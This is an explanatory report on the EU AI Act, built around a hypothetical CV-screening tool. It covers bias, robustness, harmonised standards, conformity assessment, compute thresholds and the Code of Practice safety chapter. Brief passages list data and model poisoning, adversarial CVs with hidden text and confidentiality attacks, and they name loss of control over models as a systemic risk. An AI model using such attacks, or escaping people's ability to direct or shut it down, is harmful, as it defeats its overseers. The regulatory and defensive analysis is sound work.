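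*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops can also cause distribution shift, because a model's outputs can alter the data it receives later. For instance, if applicants learn which phrases the tool rewards, they will start to use them, and the CVs will no longer resemble those in the original test.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A fixed tool that is replaced every year with a version trained on customers' shortlists creates the same loop more slowly, but it probably doesn't "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 15. Article 10 still applies, because it requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

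One remedy is for recruiters to read a random sample of the CVs that the tool would reject. The new training data would then include some good applicants whom the tool had missed. This takes staff time, and it works only if recruiters don't see the tool's scores first.

### Attacks on data, models and inputs

High-risk systems must also withstand outsiders who try to change how they behave. In addition to ordinary computer security, Article 15 lists several dangers specific to AI:

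- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, for example by inserting false hiring records.
- Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a language model that the CV firm obtained elsewhere.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone designs to make the model fail, such as a CV containing text that the software reads but a recruiter cannot see.
- Confidentiality attacks try to extract secret information from the model, which in this case could include details from the CVs it learned from.

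The provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent and detect these attacks and deal with their effects. The CV firm could hardly argue that protection against manipulated inputs is inappropriate, because every applicant has a reason to want a higher score. But a filter that rejects files with an unusual structure might also reject CVs that blind applicants wrote with assistive software, so the firm would need to test its security measures for bias too.

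Many products with digital components must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on their security. The Digital Omnibus repeats a rule from that law, under which a high-risk system that meets certain conditions counts as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The preamble limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so passwords and software updates alone should not count as protection against poisoned training data.

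### Documentation, logs and human oversight

The documentation rules affect development from the first day, because a provider cannot easily reconstruct its decisions years later. Annex IV requires the provider to describe what the system optimises for, how developers obtained and labelled the data, how much computing power they used, and which pre-trained parts they took from others. The person responsible must date and sign the test reports. The CV firm will have trouble completing this documentation if it buys old applications from a data broker that can't explain where they came from.

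Smaller companies may present the same elements in a simpler form, which the Commission has yet to establish. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

A high-risk system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people find dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* points out that the Act doesn't list the events to record, except for certain biometric systems. A useful log for the CV tool would contain the model version, each applicant's score, which applicants the recruiter saw and what the recruiter decided. Without the last two, nobody could tell later whether recruiters considered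 anyone besides the applicants the tool scored highest.

High-risk systems must also be designed so that people can oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A recruiter who sees only that a candidate scored 83 has no reason to agree or disagree. The system could show which parts of the CV raised or lowered the score, but a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model would make automation bias worse.

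### From legal requirements to checks

An assessor needs more specific instructions than "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply them. It groups the Act's duties under 11 headings. Seven come from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides these into 48 smaller requirements and gives 66 ways of checking them, drawn from technical standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers.

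They distinguish controls, which verify that a procedure or safeguard exists, from tests, which examine how the system behaves. Each check also targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. For the CV tool, an assessor might use a control to confirm that recruiters can override the ranking, and a test to check whether the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

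Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, so the list would show more about how well a firm is organised than about whether its tool works. This is partly because many of the Act's requirements concern processes and documents. On discrimination, the assessor is supposed to verify that the provider applied fairness metrics to protected groups, but the list doesn't specify a metric or a limit. The CV firm could pass that check with a ratio of 0.75, as long as it had measured the ratio.

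The team applied its list to software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers had attacked the system with artificial data. They could override its decisions, and low-confidence detections went to a person. Some other entries in the case study are still plans or recommendations, such as switching to a simpler set of rules if the model fails. The case study shows that people can fill in the list for a real product, but not that two assessors would reach the same conclusion or that the list would identify a defective system.

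The choice of case is also awkward because vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk duties will apply to them only through vehicle law. The study leaves out the car industry's own safety standards. Some checks, such as the one for an independent ethics committee, go beyond the Act. Buscemi and colleagues present the list as a starting point that others can adapt. It is useful for that, but it is not a definitive account of a provider's legal duties.

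### When failures are rare

The CV firm can easily collect thousands of applications, but a heart valve factory can collect few examples of defects because it produces very few bad valves. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines what the Act would mean for neural networks that inspect medical devices of the highest risk class, such as pacemakers and stents, during manufacture. The paper compares the Act and related AI standards with existing European and US rules for device makers and draws on consultations with experts, but does not build or test an inspection system.

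The paper assumes that such inspection software is high-risk, although it acknowledges that neither the medical device regulation nor the standards say so. The 2026 amendment makes this less certain. Software that only looks for cosmetic scratches now falls outside the definition of a safety component, but a system that checks heart valves for cracks could still meet it, because its failure would endanger a patient. However, the camera stays in the factory, so it is debatable whether it is a component of the valve.

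If the duties do apply, testing is difficult because defects are rare. Device makers commonly want 95% confidence that an inspection catches at least 99% of defects. To show this, the inspection must catch all of 299 defective parts, by the same calculation as for the CV tool's 1% threshold. If one part in 10,000 is defective, the factory must make about three million parts to collect that many. Manufacturers can create artificial defects instead, but then they have to show that these are representative of real ones.

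Zanon Diaz and colleagues find no contradiction between this method and the Act, which sets no sample size, but they expect neural networks to need larger tests than older inspection software. An engineer can read an older program's rule, such as "reject the part if this area is too dark", and test a few borderline cases, but a neural network's criteria are hidden in its internal calculations.

The paper questions tools said to reveal a model's decision criteria, such as heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Their results vary with the model and the task, and there is no agreed way to check them. The paper recommends controlling what goes into the model and verifying what comes out, as manufacturers already do with processes they can't observe directly. This seems sound for heart valves, but it would help a rejected job applicant less, because she may want to know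 why the tool rejected her in particular.

Before relying on a new system, the factory could run it for two or three months with its results hidden while people keep inspecting every part. The CV firm could do the same with a willing employer. Monitoring would have to continue afterwards even if the model never changes, because new lighting or a different supplier can change the images. Under current rules, manufacturers generally don't re-examine this kind of inspection unless something goes wrong.

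The paper also warns that storing every training image for decades could cost so much that some factories would not adopt AI inspection. It bases this on its reading of emerging standards, not on an explicit rule in the Act, so the cost may turn out smaller. As a compromise, it suggests keeping all images of defects and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because any defect the system missed will be among the images it classified as good.

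## Technical standards and proof of conformity

The AI Act doesn't specify what share of defective heart valves an inspection system must catch, or how the CV firm should measure bias. Harmonised standards are supposed to settle these details. So far the Commission has requested them only for high-risk AI systems. According to the Parliament's briefing, it had requested none for general-purpose models by October 2026.

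### From a legal requirement to a test

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy. A standard is meant to turn this into specific requirements that an assessor can check against a test report, which is impossible with the word "appropriate" alone. For example, a hypothetical standard could require the provider to choose its metrics before testing, report each with a 95% confidence interval, and repeat the calculation separately for men and women.

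Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent them its first request for standards in May 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the final text.

National delegations draft the standards in working groups. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Annex Z matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law. If the match is vague, the presumption of conformity is weak, because a provider can't show which legal duty it has met by following a clause.

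The European Commission closely follows the work on the standards but doesn't write them. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it reports that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 its staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests.

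An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since December 2023, and companies were already selling certificates for it. The Commission decided that the standard could not support the Act's article on quality management, because its aim and concept of risk were too different from the Act's. Such management standards mainly consider risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people.

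A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in any member country can comment, even if they don't belong to their national standards body. The drafters normally revise the text, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that vote for delayed AI standards that pass the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the enquiry will have to wait for the next version of the standard. If a disability group reports a serious gap in a draft, the published standard may therefore still contain that gap and still give providers a presumption of conformity.

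A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has legal effect under the Act only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may adopt them if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period and, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

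In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish its standards and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if they were inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, since officials writing common specifications would have to solve the same technical problems without the committee's experts.

### What makes AI hard to standardise

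A laboratory that tests a kettle twice should get nearly the same result, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, even with the same settings. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that tests should check for stable measurements instead of identical outputs. For example, the CV tool might score an applicant 83 on one run and 81 on the next. A standard could allow this if the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists hardly changes between runs and the provider reports the variation.

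General standards also can't set a single limit for every use. Missing one case in a hundred may be acceptable in a spam filter but not in a tool that looks for tumours. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and separate standards for each sector's limits. This is sensible, but it means that the standards now in preparation may specify how the CV firm should measure a gap between men and women but not how large a gap is too large.

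### The state of the standards

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the written procedures by which a provider organises design, testing, record-keeping and corrections. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Parliament's briefing dates publication to October, when the standard gained legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October.

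The table's information on the other standards comes mainly from *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a July 2026 overview by Danish Standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches most of the drafts to articles of the Act. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Article | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
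| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | With the Commission in July 2026, enquiry planned for September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | With the Commission in July 2026, enquiry planned for September |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Further parts of prEN 18229 | 13 and 14 | In development |
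| Accuracy and robustness | Part 2 of prEN 18229 in January 2026 | 15 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | Enquiry finished by July 2026, new vote to follow |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |

The numbering of the standards has changed during the work. A list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, now has transparency as part 2 of prEN 18229. In October 2026 every standard in the table except EN 18286 was still in development.

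CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the most delayed drafts by the end of 2026. The standards on data and bias, the two that the CV firm needs most, will probably miss that date because their enquiries were not due to start until September. The firm can gain a presumption that its procedures are in order by following EN 18286, but that presumption does not cover whether its tool treats women fairly.

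### Why the high-risk duties were postponed

CEN and CENELEC missed the first request's deadline of April 2025 and then the new deadline of August 2025. A year before the high-risk duties for AI systems were due to start, providers had no standard to follow, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise them.

In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union gives both delays as reasons for postponing the duties, arguing that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to increase costs significantly. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, so the duties will start on them even if the standards are late again.

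The case for waiting is strongest for small providers. Without a standard, each firm must invent its own way to prove that it complies, and authorities must judge different kinds of evidence. Two authorities could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same CV tool. A firm might also pay for tests in 2026 and have to repeat them once the standard appears. Large companies welcomed the delay too. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks did so; their credit scoring is a listed high-risk use.

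On the other side, the Act never made the duties conditional on these voluntary standards. The CV firm can keep logs and compare the shortlisting rates of men and women without a standard. The delay also has a lasting effect, because it gives firms more time to launch tools that the exemption for older systems will cover.

Delay also harms applicants. The supermarket chain that wrongly rejects 50 applicants a year because of a disability would reject about 67 during the 16-month postponement for listed uses. Nobody knows how many of these rejections the duties would have prevented.

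Under the Commission's 2000 Communication on precaution, regulators should compare the costs of acting with those of not acting. The Omnibus preamble discusses the cost of compliance at length but does not estimate the harm that people may suffer during the delay. Precaution deals with uncertainty about harm, whereas legislators delayed the rules because they were unsure how firms could prove compliance. That uncertainty is not evidence that the systems are safer than legislators had thought.

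Waiting for technical standards therefore fits proportionality better than precaution. A rule that nobody knows how to follow can produce a lot of paperwork and little protection. A staged start would have fitted both principles better. The duties on logging, instructions for deployers and basic bias checks could have begun in August 2026, and the duties that depend most on technical standards could have followed later.

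The compromise has also failed to satisfy those who consider the Act too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only gained time while keeping excessive demands on high-risk systems. Meanwhile, Uuk reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

### Assessment before sale

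The CV firm will assess its own tool under a procedure called internal control, which is standard for listed uses other than biometrics and requires no outside review before the sale. The firm checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, and examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

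A provider of a biometric system that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If these don't exist, or if the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Delays in the standards would therefore lead to more outside assessment of biometric systems, but not of CV-screening tools. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

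AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment procedure in that product's law, with the AI requirements added. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, and the Omnibus preamble confirms that adding high-risk AI doesn't remove this option.

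There may be too few qualified assessors. The amendment lets notified bodies that already assess such products also assess their AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin, so a body that wants to continue will need a designation under the AI Act. It can seek that designation through a single application where product law provides for one. The Commission is responsible for assessing systems that need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office's supervision.

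Once the system passes the conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance, and keeps it for ten years. It then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital if the product is only software. Providers of most systems listed in Annex III must also register themselves and their systems in the EU database before the sale. Entries for law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

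### A trial of self-assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out such a self-assessment on a system that recognises emotions in faces. The system is part of an art installation in which a camera tracks the viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They had earlier assessed the original software and found several failures, but nobody could fix them because its developers no longer maintained it.

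This time they rebuilt the model as closely as they could from its documentation, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, as a guide. It works like a long questionnaire on six subjects, including fairness, reliability and data protection, and the assessor provides evidence on each point.

The rebuilt model failed at first, partly because its data contained too little information about people's age and ethnic background to test whether it worked equally well for everyone. The researchers switched to data sets with that information and trained a new model. Testing also exposed faults that reading the documents might have missed, such as uneven performance. The new model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for fairness and reliability.

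The team examined only those two subjects because it ran out of time, though it had rated others as equally risky. The same people improved the model and judged the result, as a provider would under internal control, so the study can't show whether an independent assessor would have agreed. The study better supports the claim that assessment helps developers when they do it early, since a provider that fills in the forms after finishing its product can only record the product's faults or delay the launch.

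Autischer and colleagues point out that passing the catalogue does not prove compliance with the Act. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition is also a biometric use, so the provider of such a system could not rely on self-assessment until it had standards or common specifications to apply.

### What compliance costs

When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

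*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a more recent and much higher Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That would be 14% to 24% of the value of a €170,000 system. The two estimates may cover different systems and tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that costs have risen. Both leave out work that firms would do anyway, so they depend heavily on how careful the average firm already is.

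An estimate per system also doesn't show which firms can afford the cost. If the CV firm sells its tool to 200 employers, €40,400 comes to about €200 each, but a firm that builds a tool for one customer has to recover the whole sum from that customer. Neither estimate includes the cost of a late standard, which could be considerable for a firm that has to repeat its tests. The amendment eases the burden somewhat by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, previously open only to the smallest.

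### Supervision after sale

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, on how providers should monitor their systems in use. If it publishes on that date, the CV firm will have three months to apply the guidance before the monitoring duty begins.

A provider that learns of a serious incident must normally report it to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so systematic discrimination by the CV tool could be one.

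National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can also ask for its source code, but only if other checks have been insufficient. If they find that a risky system breaks the rules, they can order the provider to correct it or withdraw it from the market, usually within 15 working days. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, so following a standard doesn't protect a provider completely.

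Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain a provider's documents. Under the amendment, they must request them from the market surveillance authority unless other laws let them go to the company directly. This adds a step, but an equality authority probably knows more about discrimination than an office that mainly inspects products, and much therefore depends on how well the two work together.

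A provider that breaches its high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If the CV firm has a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €600,000, while a large competitor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

For most listed uses, checks by national authorities are the first outside checks on a system. They will work only if the authorities have enough staff who can examine a bias test, and several countries were late even in naming an authority.

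### Private bodies and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are written. It argued that large technology companies dominate the JTC 21 committee, and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for or read the minutes of their meetings. The committee's unelected members decide how providers should look for discrimination.

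The complaint has some support in case law. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to such standards. The Commission replies that the 2024 ruling applies to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On that reading, the public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but has a firm right to read the text only once it is too late to change it.

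The Commission also disputes that industry dominates. In a 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or described themselves as independent. This is weak evidence because the Commission has no official figures of its own, outsiders can't check the experts' affiliations, and a count of members doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. The EU does pay for some balance by giving the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

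The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

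That review is a real safeguard, but the Commission says it may only check whether a standard fulfils the law, not rewrite its technical content. The line between the two is fairly clear for kettles, but for the CV tool, the choice of fairness measure is a technical matter that also determines which applicants bear the errors. If the standard on bias sets a maximum gap between groups, a private committee will have decided how much inequality is acceptable. Without a maximum, a firm could comply fully with the standard and still shortlist far fewer qualified women than men.

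The Commission could reduce the problem by setting such limits itself, in common specifications or in its request to the standards bodies. It would then have to defend them in public, and the Parliament could question it about them. The committee would still describe how to measure the gap reliably, which is what it does best.

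## Duties for general-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The laboratory that supplies the CV firm's language model has had legal duties since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them, as the National Law Review notes. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

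The laboratory's duties depend mostly on how much computation it used to train the model. Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the model probably counts as general-purpose. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, a presumption of systemic risk brings four heavier duties.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

Companies can't easily measure whether a model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video.

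The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The figure of 10<sup>23</sup> is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Act's preamble treats models of that size as general if they were trained on enough data.

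The line matches model size only loosely. Among the eight models the Commission used as a check, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the line, at 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Another with 600 million parameters falls above it, at 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. In July 2025 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the line and another 126 that might be.

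The guidelines allow exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations only to transcribe speech meets the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it does just one task. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

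### Calculating the systemic-risk threshold

For a typical language model, a provider can estimate the training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 100 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion, the estimates are:

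Smaller model: 6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Larger model: 6 × (400 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The larger model is well above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A provider can also calculate the number of training operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Training the larger model would take about 53 days on 16,000 chips that each run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

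The smaller model is only 10% below the threshold, but the guidelines accept estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> when the true figure is 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold.

Providers must also count computation outside the main training run. Suppose the laboratory used an older model, also with 100 billion parameters, to generate 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and put only the best tenth into the training data. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text took 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. All of these operations count, including those used to generate the discarded text, unless the text is publicly accessible. They raise the smaller model's total to 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the presumption applies.

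A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve chips months ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate whether they will reach it before the main training run starts. The laboratory would therefore have to report the larger model before it finished training it.

### Contesting the presumption

If the larger model turns out to be mediocre, the laboratory can argue in its Article 52 notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It would have to show that the model can't match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The laboratory bears the burden of proof and must meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission decides. The case will be harder to make the further the model is above the threshold.

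The European Commission doesn't consider safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. A model that could assist in a cyberattack falls into this category even if it has filters that block such requests. The filters count only towards the duty to reduce that risk.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable.

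The required level of capability rises as the leading models improve, so a model just over the threshold has a better case for exemption now than it would have had in 2024. A provider whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But the guidelines describe no similar review for a model that the presumption covered when it was new and that rivals have since overtaken.

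### What compute measures badly

Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, and some developers get much more capable models from the same amount than others. Better algorithms and cleaner data can make a model more capable without adding operations. A model may also solve harder problems when it has more time to reason or access to tools, which involves computation after training.

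Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a particular problem because the operations used to train the large model don't count towards the small model's total. A laboratory could therefore distil its 400-billion-parameter model into one that is nearly as capable but stays under the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

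The threshold also goes out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter said they had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise it, add measures of capability or create a fast way to contest the presumption.

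Of these, the fast procedure seems the most urgent. Setting the threshold too low is tolerable if providers of ordinary models can quickly get an exemption, whereas setting it too high lets dangerous models go unnoticed. Without such a procedure, the AI Office would spend its time on reports about models that are no longer near the frontier, and smaller companies would have to meet obligations designed for the largest laboratories.

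### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk.

| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | 53 | All providers, with an exemption for open-source models |
| Give information to companies that build systems on the model | 53 | All providers, with an exemption for open-source models |
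| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | All providers |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | All providers |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk |
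| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk |

Article 53 is mostly about openness. Its copyright duty refers to a rule that lets authors and publishers reserve their works from automated text and data mining. The laboratory must explain in its policy how it finds and respects those reservations. The public summary gives rights holders some idea of what data the laboratory used. Unlike Article 10, which will apply to the CV firm, neither duty sets a standard for the quality or balance of the data.

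The open-source exemption is narrow. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters and allow everyone to use, change and redistribute the model for free. A licence doesn't qualify if it covers only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because a model's parameters reveal little about that data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

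Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it, under Article 54, with the same exemption for open-source models.

### The Code's safety chapter

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53. Its third chapter, on safety and security, contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote this chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

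Unlike the Act, this chapter cites the precautionary principle by name, in its recitals. Providers should therefore consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading, and they can't dismiss a danger just because their current model doesn't show it.

This fits the *Alpharma* judgment reasonably well, because a projection from measured trends is more than conjecture, at least over a year or two. Under another recital, the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk.

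The first commitment is to write a safety and security framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risk in all its models. The framework must state when the company will run quick tests during development, what level of risk it accepts, and which safeguards it needs at each level. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next risk level. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

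Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for an attacker to develop a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, such as automating attacks on power or water networks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do.

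The company must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The chapter's examples include risks to public mental health and non-discrimination. Bias in hiring probably wouldn't qualify, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The CV tool's bias therefore falls mainly under the rules on high-risk systems.

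For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which the risk could cause harm. To analyse them, it gathers information from research, past incidents and experts, tests the model, and works out the steps that could lead to harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate", so the difficulties that Gasiola and colleagues found in measuring risks to rights apply here too.

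### When the risk is not acceptable

The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined in its framework. For the four named risks, tiers are compulsory. They must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

A company's framework for biological risk might, for example, have three tiers. Tier 1 would cover models that offer no more help than a search engine, tier 2 would cover models that help a trained biologist solve laboratory problems, and tier 3 would cover models that could guide a beginner through the whole process. The framework would allow the company to release a tier 2 model with strong filters, but not a tier 3 model.

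The company must add a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after testing and users can get around safeguards. If the larger model scored just below tier 3, a company applying a reasonable margin would probably treat it as tier 3.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It must hold the model back, restrict access or, if the model is already on the market, withdraw or recall it as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and decision.

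This is the strongest promise in the chapter, and it covers development and internal use as well as sale. It is disputed whether the Act covers development and internal use too. Because the promise includes the words "as necessary", the company can choose between a mild restriction and a recall. The Code is voluntary, so a company that broke the promise would not automatically breach the Act, but it would lose its main evidence that it complies with the Act.

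### Safeguards and the model report

Safety measures change what people can do with a model. The company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or at first give access only to vetted users. The measures have to withstand attempts to defeat them, including retraining the model to remove the refusals.

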